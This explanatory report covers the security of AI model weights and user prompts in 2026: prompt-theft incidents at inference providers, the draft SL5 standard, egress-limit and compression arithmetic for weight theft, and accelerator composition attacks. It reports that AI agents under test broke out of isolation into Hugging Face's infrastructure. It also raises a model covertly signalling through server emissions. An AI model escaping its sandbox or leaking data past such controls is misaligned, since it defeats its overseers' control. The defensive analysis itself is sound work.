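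The use of a key proves that someone read the prompt, but it doesn't always show where, because a prompt may pass through several companies and the customer often knows only one of them. One of the keys that the seller in France used had been sent to a different company, a router that passes requests on to providers. That router had been quietly forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace. Prompts sent to US companies that resell the Chinese lab's models also ended up at the lab. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems it could not identify.

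A customer with one misused key could therefore easily blame the wrong company. The late-October theft is much stronger evidence, because about 200 keys had gone to the same provider and the losses occurred in the same short periods.

An unused key is much weaker evidence, because a thief may not have copied that prompt or tried the key. If a thief copies 1% of a provider's traffic and tries one in ten of the keys they find, each baited prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the theft. With 200 prompts, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.999^200, or 18%. With 2,000 prompts, it is 86%. If the thief only reads the prompts and never uses a key or link, the chance is zero however many prompts the researchers send. The experiment is therefore much better at catching thieves who want logins than spies who want to know what a company is working on.

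Dragos sells security products, so it has a commercial incentive to report alarming results. But one of the companies best placed to judge its findings took them seriously.

### OpenRouter's response

OpenRouter lets developers send requests to many providers through a single connection. On November 22, 2026, it removed three providers and withdrew 125 endpoints from its Zero Data Retention list, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). An endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model, so a single provider can account for many. OpenRouter said it had notified customers who might be affected and that the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

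As of December 1, OpenRouter had not named the three providers. They may not be the three that Dragos found breached, because the researchers had also reported providers that broke their own data policies.

Zero Data Retention would not have stopped the thefts because, as Moore put it, "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." A provider with this policy deletes prompts only after answering them, and the intruder copied them as they arrived.

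OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method for continuous testing, and the 125 endpoints must pass validation before they return to the list. This improves on trusting a written policy, but if the validation relies on bait, a pass will show only that nobody took the bait.

### Which protections would have helped

AI workloads can also break out of their isolation. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI (2026) was testing did so and reached part of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. Hugging Face reported the intrusion in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

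The companies have not said whether firmware checks, confidential computing or an egress limit would have stopped these incidents, so the judgments in the table are based on how each protection works.

| Incident | Entry point | Layer that failed | Firmware checks | Confidential computing | Egress limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks, October 6 | Stolen internal credentials | Control of logins | No | For weights and datasets, if only attested servers could get the decryption keys | Not for passwords and billing data |
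| Fireworks, October 24 | A cloud company hosting its development machines | Separation from a supplier | Probably not | Yes if the intruder came through the host, no if they had a valid login | Possibly, depending on the size of the files |
| Uber's and Cursor's shared storage | Credentials held by Fireworks | Control of logins | No | No, because the storage service decrypts files for any valid login | Unlikely, since the data were small |
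| Largest theft found by Dragos | The point where requests arrive | Security of the provider's network | Probably not | Yes, if users encrypted prompts for an attested virtual machine | No |
| Chinese AI lab | None needed | The provider's data policy | No | Only if users could check that the software kept and shared nothing | No |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's test environment | Isolation of the tests | No | Unlikely | Only if it blocked outside connections completely |

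Confidential computing has the most favorable entries, but each has a condition. It would have stopped the thief Dragos found only if users' encrypted connections ended inside the virtual machine rather than at the edge of the provider's network. That is harder to arrange with a service like OpenRouter, which may choose the provider only after the prompt arrives.

Encryption would not have kept the weights at Fireworks secret if the stolen login also let the intruder edit the policy controlling access to the encryption key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic described this weakness.

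Egress limits do poorly against these intruders because they work best against the theft of very large files, and most of what was taken was small. Suppose a provider receives a million prompts a day, averaging 4 kilobytes each, for a total of 4 gigabytes. An egress limit of 4 gigabytes a day would mean that stealing the 2-terabyte model from the earlier examples took 500 days, but it could still let an intruder copy every prompt.

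Even some weights are small enough for an intruder to copy out. Customers who adapt an open model often train a compact add-on instead of changing the whole model. For a table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, the add-on might consist of two thin tables, 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192. Together they hold 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% of the roughly 67 million in the full table. At that ratio, the add-on for a 2-terabyte model would be about 8 gigabytes. Fireworks has not said whether the intruder reached add-ons of this kind.

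Cheaper measures would probably have prevented more of the damage. Where its suppliers allow it, Cursor has since restricted which networks its credentials work from. It has also begun scanning more of its stored data for forgotten passwords. Uber and Cursor could also have shared less data with Fireworks, for shorter periods.

### Keeping the service running

This encryption does not keep a service available. After the breaches, Fireworks temporarily disabled some of its dataset upload and download features, Notion switched off the feature that had used the transcripts, and Cursor shut down more of its services than the evidence required. These precautions were sensible, but customers lost access to working systems.

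A physical strike on a datacenter would cause a much longer interruption. Encryption might keep the weights on the damaged hardware secret, but the service could continue only if the company had another copy of the model and enough accelerators in a different building. The company would have to guard every extra copy, but keeping the weights in a single well-protected building increases the risk of losing the service.

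### The thefts nobody reports

These cases are only a sample. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026), which lists security failures from a few weeks of late 2026, also includes a breach at Lightning AI, a cloud platform for AI developers, and a supply-chain attack on LiteLLM, software that connects programs to different AI models. More importantly, the sample is biased toward intruders who made themselves easy to notice.

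The thief in Dragos's experiment made tens of thousands of requests to AWS with stolen keys. The intruder at Cursor put malware in a public marketplace. A state that copied a model's weights and ran them in its own buildings would have no reason to do anything so visible. The same bias affects the table's firmware column, which shows no clear success for firmware checks, partly because an intruder who hid malicious firmware well would probably not be in the table. Someone who read memory with an interposer would be just as hard to find.

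Victims also have different reasons to disclose a breach. Uber notified state authorities because US states require it when driver's license data leak. Stolen weights don't identify people who must be notified. California requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to its Office of Emergency Services, but the public may never see the report. Early statements can also be wrong in good faith. Fireworks first said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, then confirmed within about a month that an intruder had reached incomplete weights.

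None of the companies in these cases reported the theft of a leading developer's finished weights, but this is weak evidence that no such theft occurred. If only one such theft in ten became public, there would be a 73% chance (0.9³) that three thefts all stayed secret.

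## Expert designs for resisting a state attacker

The draft SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force, is the most detailed public plan for stopping a state attacker. It is based on expert judgment rather than test results. The task force started in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit.

The draft followed nine months of workshops and research with about 100 specialists from AI companies, government and datacenter operators. Its acknowledged contributors include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), though they do not necessarily endorse all of it. There is no public record of a facility that meets the whole draft, or of a test of one.

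Version 0.1 came out in March 2026. A June update, still numbered 0.1, lists 43 requirements, according to the web edition by Thiergart and colleagues. They cover only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The aim is for AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Companies could switch to that level within three to six months of deciding to and would not have to run at it all the time, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

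The assumed attacker is at the top of RAND's scale, with about 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Spread over four years, that is $250,000 per person per year, so salaries could use up most of it. But the attacker also has the state's existing spy networks and infrastructure, which may have taken decades to build. The designs are mainly for an AI company that is close to automating its own research, whose model a rival state might want to steal or sabotage.

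### The building

The draft's construction rules come from ICD 705, the US directive for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. Every system with a network path to protected information must be inside such a room, which the draft calls a Red Zone.

| Measure | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure | Continuous walls, floor and ceiling that dampen sound, normally without windows | Leaves no hidden way in, and stops eavesdropping |
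| Entry traps | Two interlocking doors with sensors and several identity checks | Stops an intruder from following an employee in or using a borrowed badge |
| Two-person rule | Two authorized people present at all times | One bribed or threatened employee cannot tamper with a server unseen |
| Alarms | Response within 5 minutes if material is in the open, 15 if it is in approved locked containers | Guards can catch an intruder before they leave |
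| Devices | No wireless equipment, cameras or microphones | A phone or hidden transmitter could bypass the controls on the network |
| Power supply | Dedicated equipment that smooths the current | Changes in power use can reveal what a chip is doing |
| Racks | Shielding of 100 decibels from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz | Stops outsiders from picking up the servers' radio emissions |

A running server holds readable weights, so the five-minute limit would presumably apply to it. But a thief can pull out a drive in seconds, so the guards have to stop the thief from leaving with it.

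Every 10 decibels of shielding cuts a signal's power to a tenth, so 100 decibels cuts it to a ten-billionth. In open space, power falls with the square of distance, so a receiver that could have picked up the unshielded signal from a kilometer away would have to be within a centimeter. This much shielding is useful even though a 2-terabyte model would take very long to leak by radio, because the 256-bit key that unlocks an encrypted copy could leak quickly. Another concern is that an advanced AI model could deliberately vary a server's emissions to send messages.

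The experts haven't settled whether the racks need the full 100 decibels, whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or who should inspect the result. Under the draft, the company's own security chief certifies the facility, but a government inspector would have less reason to overlook an expensive mistake.

### The people inside

The physical rules depend on the two people in the room being trustworthy. The draft sorts all jobs into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office access to custody of the weights. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modeled on the one for US security clearances, and at the top two levels the company also interviews the applicant and their references. Those with access to more sensitive material must report foreign contacts and travel plans, and custodians accept restrictions on their work after they leave. The company repeats its checks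 every 18 months at the lowest level and 13 months at the highest.

Only people at the highest level can enter a Red Zone without an escort. Important operations on the weights also need approval from two people, at least one of them a custodian.

Software can enforce this by splitting a key. Suppose the key is 0110. The system gives one person a random number, 1011, and the other 1101, which has a 1 wherever the key and the random number differ. Comparing the two shares the same way gives 0110 again. Either share alone is useless, because it could belong to any four-bit key.

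If a foreign state has recruited 2 of 100 custodians, a randomly chosen custodian is a spy 1 time in 50, while a randomly chosen pair consists of two spies 1 time in 4,950. The second figure holds only if the spies can't choose their partners, so someone else has to assign the shifts and keep changing them.

### A network with no way out

The SL5 network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can include several sites, even city offices, as long as each meets the building rules. The network contains the weight enclaves, which hold every system that works directly on protected weights.

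Each enclave has to fit in one building, and a company can't connect two enclaves directly by network. To move more data than the egress limit allows, staff carry it on encrypted drives. Only tested and signed software runs in an enclave, and nobody can write and try out code there. Experiments that AI models write for themselves run elsewhere in the SL5 network, in confined environments.

Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so an attacker who knows a flaw in one still has to break the other. Traffic that leaves an enclave's Red Zone has to travel through hardened, alarmed conduit, even when it is encrypted.

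Incoming data is also a danger, because an attacker could plant text or code in it that corrupts a model trained on it. New data therefore goes first to a physically separate area for automatic screening, and people review anything flagged. However, according to the paper, no known screening method is reliable against a skilled attacker.

These rules suit a company's internal research much better than a public chatbot, whose users connect over the internet. In a 2025 talk, Thiergart's list of unsolved problems included whether a company could keep serving a model at all under SL5.

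### How long a theft would take

The egress limit is there in case everything else fails. Hardware at the enclave's boundary caps the flow of outgoing data, so the cap holds even if an intruder controls every server inside and nobody has noticed. The shortest possible theft takes:

time = size / rate

The 2-terabyte model from the earlier examples is 16 trillion bits. Copying it out over a link of 10 gigabits per second would take 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. If the enclave only has to send out 100,000 tokens of answers per second, at 16 bits per token (enough to number 65,536 different tokens), it needs 1.6 megabits per second. Capping the link at that rate would increase the time needed to steal the model to 10 million seconds, or about 116 days.

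| Change | Size | Cap | Shortest theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 terabytes | 1.6 megabits per second | 116 days |
| Thief compresses the weights to 1.15 bits per parameter | 288 gigabytes | 1.6 megabits per second | 17 days |
| Smaller model | 100 gigabytes | 1.6 megabits per second | 6 days |
| Ten times the demand | 2 terabytes | 16 megabits per second | 12 days |
| Compression and ten times the demand | 288 gigabytes | 16 megabits per second | 40 hours |

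Demand is the hardest of these to avoid. Asad and Grunseid got about 6,000 tokens per second from one eight-GPU server with a much smaller model, so only 17 such servers would produce 100,000 tokens per second. A site with 1,000 of them would need a cap of 96 megabits per second, which would let the 2-terabyte model leave in 46 hours. Thiergart and colleagues set no figure for the cap. They assume that the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and say a company needs other controls where that isn't true.

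A company can reduce how much data has to leave the enclave. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the enclave can delete that reasoning before sending the answer. If nine tokens in ten are reasoning, the cap on outgoing data can be a tenth as high, and the theft would take more than three years. The enclave can also combine results before sending them, or send only a plan for an experiment and let a less valuable model outside carry it out.

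*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that a thief can compress a model much further than a company, which needs the compressed model to still run well. The thief can repair the damage with more training after stealing the compressed copy.

The researchers shrank a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. After they repaired it with further training, it scored 54.9% on a general knowledge test, compared with 56.5% for the original. A 7-billion-parameter model did much worse, falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.52 bits, though they repaired it with a twentieth as much training data. They suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold, but at that size they measured only how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, not whether the model still worked. The table's figure of 17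 days is therefore plausible for a leading model, but nobody has shown that it is achievable.

A thief who used the whole capped connection would cut off every user, and somebody would notice. Brown and colleagues assume a more careful thief, who hides the weights inside normal-looking answers to accounts under the thief's control. In their example, the model has 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, the thief controls 200,000 accounts, and a tenth of each answer is hidden data. Their assumptions give these times:

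| What each account receives per day | Uncompressed weights | Weights compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

They also assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day. For text alone, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing undetected from 0.25% to 83%. The 32-fold compression is optimistic for the thief, since the small model already lost 8 points at about 28-fold. The effect of voice and video doesn't depend on compression, and a simple remedy is for the enclave to send out text and let other servers turn it into speech or pictures.

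Brown and colleagues tried three ways of protecting the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress. They also rearranged the weights constantly so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together, but a mathematical method could at least partly undo the rearrangement. Hiding an identifying mark in the weights worked best. The mark took a tenth of a second to compute, recorded where and when that copy was in use, and survived further training. However, it helps only after a theft, and the researchers did not test whether a thief could remove it.

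Small secrets still get through. At 1.6 megabits per second, a 100-kilobyte file describing a new training method leaves in half a second.

### What the standard asks of accelerators

Inside the enclave, the draft treats the host as a possible enemy and expects each accelerator to protect itself.

| Requirement | Purpose | NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| The accelerator controls access to its own memory | A hijacked host cannot read the weights or change the rules | Depends on a TEE on the host processor |
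| Only signed code runs, including the small programs for each calculation | An intruder cannot run a program that copies the weights | Depends on a TEE on the host processor |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Tapping a cable reveals nothing | Available on the B200 in confidential mode |
| Detection of tampering, and a response such as erasing secrets | Someone who opens the chip finds nothing | NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks |
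| Protection against harmful combinations of permitted operations | A hijacked host cannot build a leak from approved parts | None |

The dependence on the host is the most serious gap, because cheap interposers have defeated host TEEs. A state would still have to get an interposer past the guards and the two-person rule, or tamper with the server before it arrived.

Tamper response matters because the weights are readable somewhere inside a working accelerator. Other secure hardware commonly has a mesh of fine wires around the chip. Drilling through the mesh breaks a wire, which causes the chip to erase its keys. A false alarm would interrupt the work but not destroy the model, since the company can reload it from an encrypted master copy.

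Buyers also have trouble checking what they get. NVIDIA's system is proprietary and so complex that *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of it, first had to reconstruct how it works. Thiergart and colleagues tell companies to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the host can't read their memory and that they reject unsigned code. Like other functional tests, these can catch a missing feature but probably not a hidden back door.

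### Ascend-CC and leaks from permitted operations

A research design called Ascend-CC shows that an accelerator can do without a trusted host. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *Ascend-CC*, built it at Huawei's Zurich research center and ETH Zurich by changing the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator. They did not change the hardware. It works like this:

1. The model's owner and the user each agree on a secret key with the accelerator, which proves its identity with a key from the factory.
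2. The owner encrypts the weights and the programs that process them, and the user encrypts the prompt. The host copies everything to the accelerator but can read none of it.
3. The host gives the command to start. The accelerator first cuts off the host's access to the memory involved.
4. The accelerator checks that the right programs are lined up in the right order. Only then does it decrypt the weights and the prompt.
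5. It calculates the answer and encrypts it with the user's key.
6. It lets the host collect the encrypted answer and erases the prompt.

If the host interrupts step 3, the accelerator never decrypts anything. NVIDIA's design, by contrast, relies on a TEE on the host.

The check in step 4 deals with composition attacks, in which a hijacked host combines permitted operations to leak data. Suppose one layer of a model has three rows of weights: (2, 5), (7, 1) and (4, 3). To process an input, the accelerator multiplies each row by the corresponding number in the input and adds the results. The input (1, 2, 1) gives (20, 10), which mixes all three rows. But the input (0, 1, 0) gives (7, 1), which is the second row of weights.

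Normally this does no harm, because the result passes through many more layers before anything leaves the chip. A host that could skip those layers and send the result directly off the chip would obtain the weights row by row. Checking each program's signature wouldn't reveal the problem, because multiplying and sending a result are both permitted operations.

No one can check every possible sequence of operations, because 30 permitted operations can form 30^10, or about 590 trillion, sequences of ten. Ascend-CC instead allows only the sequence that the model's owner approved. If a hijacked host adds, removes or reorders a step, the codes no longer match and the accelerator stops. A separate rule prevents the host from giving the weights' location as the place to read the output.

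Thiergart and colleagues also mention merging many small operations into a few large ones and verifying that the large ones can't leak data, alone or in combination. This approach doesn't require the chip maker's help, but it makes the software harder to write. *WADJET* (2026) addresses the related problem of authorizing whole jobs, for accelerators built on chips that customers can reconfigure.

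Ascend-CC generally added less than 0.1% to the time Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters took to answer. The delay reached 16% with a tiny model and very short prompts, where encryption takes up more of the total time. These tests handled one request at a time on one chip with 32 gigabytes of memory. Dhar and colleagues did not test the design on many chips that constantly exchange data, which a leading model needs. They also left out side channels, and they argued informally that the design is secure rather than proving it mathematically.

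The design also concentrates all trust in the accelerator's maker. A US company worried about China is unlikely to choose Huawei, but Dhar and colleagues say the approach extends to GPUs and TPUs. A fixed sequence suits a finished model that repeats the same calculation, but researchers change their programs constantly. According to the SL5 paper, it is not yet clear whether such checks are practical for training or for studying a model's internals.

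### Objections and replies

Many researchers would find the SL5 rules hard to work under. Thiergart said in 2025 that government-style compartments would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that engineers don't want to move to a datacenter in the desert. The draft partly addresses these concerns by allowing secure offices in cities and less restricted experiments outside the enclaves. People who study the weights directly would still have to get each program tested and signed before running it.

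Training across several sites may become impossible. At two bytes per parameter, one set of updates for a 2-trillion-parameter model is 4 terabytes, which would take 231 days to send at 1.6 megabits per second. A daily courier with encrypted drives would be much faster, but allows only one exchange a day. In ordinary training, the accelerators exchange updates at every step, and a step can take seconds. One speculative suggestion is that some forms of reinforcement learning might manage with daily exchanges. If they can't, a company would need a single site large enough for the whole job.

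The task force responds to these drawbacks mainly by proposing that a company can prepare now and accept the restrictions only when its models become dangerous enough. This is reasonable, but it assumes several months' warning and does nothing about a copy stolen before the restrictions take effect.

Private vetting is an acknowledged weakness. A company can interview an applicant's friends, but it can't search intelligence files for the applicant's name, and laws in states such as California and Illinois may limit how closely it monitors staff. Official clearances would help, but Thiergart considers the process too slow for an industry that employs many people who aren't US citizens.

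The draft suggests classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. Nevo cites the rules for nuclear power as a precedent for stricter screening in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) go further in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, arguing that the US government should treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. In the meantime, the two-person rule reduces the harm from one bad hire, but a state that works at it for years could place two agents.

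The authors are also unsure whether any long-distance link can resist a state. If an attacker has a 1% chance of knowing a flaw in each of two encryption devices, the chance of knowing one in both is 1 in 10,000, provided the flaws are unrelated. But they may be related, because two manufacturers can use the same algorithm, and a mathematical weakness in it, like those Anthropic and OpenAI announced, could compromise both devices. Using different algorithms as well as different manufacturers would help. The safest choice is to send nothing valuable over such links, which again rules out most multi-site training.

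Some security specialists doubt that anyone can keep a file in daily use from a determined state for even two years. The SL5 paper claims only that its design "could plausibly thwart" such an attacker, and Thiergart has argued that defenders can at least make an attack much more expensive. Delay also has some value, since a model that takes a year to steal may be out of date by the time it is stolen. The same specialists expect companies to reject the most painful rules, adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. That is easy to believe, especially if the company certifies itself.

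Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report on model weights, agreed in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of leading AI systems and defend them against the most capable states. Nevo proposes starting with small government-backed sites that run finished models but don't train them, before spending tens of billions of dollars on full-scale ones. Under the proposal, the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every three months, using undisclosed software flaws, break-ins and borrowed employee logins. Surviving several rounds of attacks would be much better evidence of a site's security than any draft design.

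## What standards bodies and AI companies document

Few outsiders will get to attack an AI datacenter as Nevo proposes, so most people have to judge its security from documents. A standard describes the protections that should exist. A certificate means that an auditor checked what the company chose to include in the audit. A company's own policies and reports describe what it intends to do and, if it is candid, what has gone wrong.

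### NIST's draft

The White House's AI Action Plan called for new technical standards for high-security AI datacenters. So far, NIST has produced a draft, SP 800-239 (Guo and Tomlinson, July 27, 2026). It analyzes threats and makes basic recommendations, but it doesn't list requirements that a datacenter could be checked against.

Guo and Tomlinson started from the supercomputers that scientists use for simulations. NIST had already analyzed the threats to those machines and written a security overlay for them, which adapts a general catalog of security measures to one kind of system. The new draft could therefore concentrate on how AI datacenters differ from those supercomputers.

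| | Scientific supercomputer | AI datacenter | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside access | Researchers log in and submit jobs | A gateway also answers requests from customers and their software | More ways in, and customers who probe the model |
| Running jobs | Mostly batch scheduling | Increasingly containers and virtual machines | Escapes from one tenant to another |
| Hardware | Fewer accelerators | Dense racks, with several kinds of accelerator on the market | More firmware and drivers, often poorly monitored |
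| Data | Mainly fast shared file systems | Huge stores of raw data, much of it from outside | Theft, and poisoned training data |

Their threat list includes tampered firmware, hostile tenants and dishonest insiders. It also includes problems that encryption would do little to prevent:

- **Distillation.** Customers train a cheaper imitation of a model on its answers, without ever touching the weights.
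- **Denial of service.** Attackers send requests that need unusual amounts of computation, or cut off live data that a model is training on.
- **Silent data corruption.** A defective chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. This is an accident, but an operator may have trouble telling it from sabotage.
- **Scale.** Hardware in the largest datacenters fails daily or even hourly. A server that goes offline while someone fits an interposer may attract little attention.

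Guo and Tomlinson recommend a well-guarded gateway, extensive logging, and human approval for critical steps such as deploying a new model. They also recommend "zero trust", in which the system checks every request, even from inside the network. For hardware, they recommend roots of trust and confidential computing. They mention that some high-security datacenters can limit the flow of data through their gateways, but give no figures.

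Two of these recommendations conflict. Logging prompts and answers helps an operator catch distillation, while confidential computing is meant to hide them from the operator. If the hospital in the earlier example encrypts its prompts all the way to the TEE, the gateway cannot log them in readable form. Any check for abuse would have to run inside the TEE, in software the hospital has agreed to.

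The draft also describes confidential computing as isolating data from datacenter operators, but the interposer attacks showed that this isolation fails against an operator who can open the server. The draft includes no remedy because it assigns the building, staff, power, cooling and supply chain to NIST's companion project.

Guo and Tomlinson accepted comments until September 25, 2026. As of early December, NIST does not appear to have published a later version or any of the companion work.

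The draft is voluntary for private companies but may not remain so. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that earlier NIST publications became conditions of federal contracts. The firm helps clients comment on NIST drafts, so it has a reason to stress their importance, but cloud providers that sell to the US government must already follow SP 800-53, NIST's general catalog of security measures.

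### Where the general standards stop fitting

AI companies can already choose from many security standards. In *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, assessed how well they fit AI data centers. It covered NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-53, SP 800-171 (rules for contractors that hold sensitive government information) and AI Risk Management Framework. It also covered the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, the SOC 2 audit scheme and the Cloud Security Alliance's checklists.

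The think tank considered one case, a datacenter that a single company owns and uses to train leading models. It concluded that the standards work well in the settings they were designed for, but that they weren't designed for this kind of datacenter.

| Area | What works in an ordinary datacenter | What is different in AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Firewalls inspect data entering and leaving | Most data moves between accelerators inside |
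| Management controllers | Operators can often contain a break-in | A break-in can spread across the whole cluster |
| Suppliers | Buyers have more choice and more leverage | A few companies make the key parts, each with its own firmware |
| Saved copies | Backups are for recovery | Every checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model |
| Response to an alarm | Staff take the suspect machine offline | Stopping a training run wastes expensive computing time |
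| Radio and other emissions | Usually a concern only at classified sites | A state may consider the model worth listening for |

Network traffic in AI clusters is hard to inspect largely because there is so much of it. Each of the DGX B300's eight GPU network cards can carry 800 gigabits per second, so a cluster of 1,000 of these servers could move 6.4 million gigabits per second. If one firewall could inspect 1,000 gigabits per second, the operator would need 6,400 firewalls, or more than six per server. The cards can also write directly into another machine's memory without involving its operating system, so the data may bypass security software on the host.

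Operators can still watch the cluster's edges, where much less data passes, and control which machines connect to it. The edges therefore matter more, and an intruder who gets past them may be able to move around unobserved.

General standards leave each company to identify its own valuable data, so a developer could meet a standard while treating checkpoints of its model weights as routine backups. A training run that saves the 2-terabyte model from the earlier examples every hour for 60 days makes 1,440 copies, and a thief needs only one good copy. The Foundation for American Innovation wants companies to name weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical assets, and to guard checkpoint storage as strictly as their most privileged systems.

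It also recommends placing BMCs and other management systems in the most protected class of network, and planning for events that ordinary incident plans rarely cover, such as stolen weights or a poisoned checkpoint.

The think tank proposes an overlay on SP 800-53 as a future standard, starting from the set of measures for high-impact systems. NIST's supercomputer overlay starts from the moderate set, which is a weak starting point for protecting a file that states want to steal. One advantage of an overlay is that companies and auditors already know the underlying catalog. The SL5 Task Force's draft is also an overlay.

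### SL3 as a goal without a public standard

Overlays for less extreme attackers may be on the way. NIST held an online workshop, *Securing AI Data Center* (2026), on July 22 and 23, just before the draft came out. The agenda lists a talk by Jair Aguirre of RAND called "RAND SL3 Standard" and one by Tomlinson on an "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework" from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST where Tomlinson works. Neither the standard nor the framework appears to be public.

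The center has since changed its name. An October press release from the NSA (2026) calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Until RAND publishes its standard, the best public definition of SL3 comes from Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024), who give example measures for each level. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, already sets SL3 as the minimum security goal in an example framework for developers. But the 2024 measures are only examples, and they don't specify details such as how many people may have access to the weights or how an assessor should test the limits on access. Two companies with quite different defenses could therefore both say in good faith that they had reached SL3.

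### What a certificate covers

ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 involve outside auditors. To get an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a company decides which parts of its business to include, then goes through a list of 93 controls and can leave some out if it explains why. For a SOC 2 report, the company describes a system and the controls on it, and an accounting firm tests whether those controls exist. For the more demanding version, Type II, the firm also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months.

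The scope is therefore the first thing to check. OpenAI has said that its SOC 2 report covers its API and the business versions of ChatGPT. The report is useful to a company that sends OpenAI its data, but it isn't evidence about the security of the computers OpenAI uses to train its models.

Auditors also work from samples. Suppose a company granted access to sensitive systems 1,000 times in a year, 20 of them without proper approval, and an auditor examines 25 records at random. The chance of finding at least one bad record is about 1 − 0.98^25, or 40%. If a spy arranged a single improper grant, the chance of finding it is 2.5%. This kind of audit is much better at finding sloppy habits than at finding a careful attacker. Fireworks AI advertised SOC 2 compliance before both of its breaches.

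### What developers say they do

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, a policy on what they will do as their models become more dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of twelve companies and includes security for model weights among the common elements. The table covers four of these companies. The entries for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta describe their 2025 frameworks and statements, which the companies may have revised since.

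| Developer | Level claimed or aimed for | Measures named | Attackers excluded | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3, on its own scale, since May 2025 | Egress limits, two-person approval, control of software on staff computers, controlled system changes | States that target it specifically, a few groups with state-level resources, and some insiders | Current policy provides for outside review of its risk reports |
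| OpenAI | "High", on its own scale | Access control, hardened systems, egress controls, monitoring | Not specified | Framework calls for independent security audits |
| Google DeepMind | SL2 to SL4, recommended according to the model's abilities | Those suited to each RAND level | Depends on the level | None specified for security |
| Meta | None | Restricted access, and protection against hacking and theft | Not specified | None specified for security |

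Google DeepMind is the only one of the four to use RAND's scale directly. It recommends SL2 for models that could seriously help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate that research. The recommendations apply to the whole industry, and Google DeepMind doesn't claim to have reached any of these levels.

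Meta promises the least protection, securing its most dangerous category of model only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", which leaves Meta to decide how much security it can afford.

None of the twelve companies in METR's comparison is Chinese, although Zhipu AI signed the international commitments of May 2024 to publish a safety framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk management framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025, but it gives general guidance for developers and doesn't describe how the laboratory secures its own servers. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so their makers have less reason to guard the finished weights, though users' prompts and unreleased models still need protection.

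Anthropic gives more detail than the others. In May 2025 it announced its ASL-3 protections, which are meant to stop non-state attackers. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own AI Safety Level scale and is easily confused with RAND's SL3. The protections include limits on outbound data that can block a transfer that looks like theft in progress. Anthropic called these limits preliminary and expected to tighten them.

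Eight days before that announcement, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) narrowed the standard to exclude "sophisticated" insiders, roughly those with lasting access to systems that process weights. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so ASL-3 is weaker on this point. The policy also excluded states that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten other groups with state-level resources. Anthropic argued that its models would add little to the harm such attackers could already do. That argument is reasonable for weapons, but it doesn't cover what a rival state would gain by taking the model and the research behind it.

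Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026, includes rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy voluntary, so the company could change its scope again. In a separate roadmap, Anthropic says it wants to prevent sabotage and manipulation of models as well as theft.

Anthropic's risk reports are better evidence than its policies because they include failures. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August 2026 report describes an incident that Anthropic contained within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took model weights or customer data, or breached the company's core networks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the document, points out that Anthropic's offline monitoring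 still doesn't cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters, which are obvious targets for a dishonest insider.

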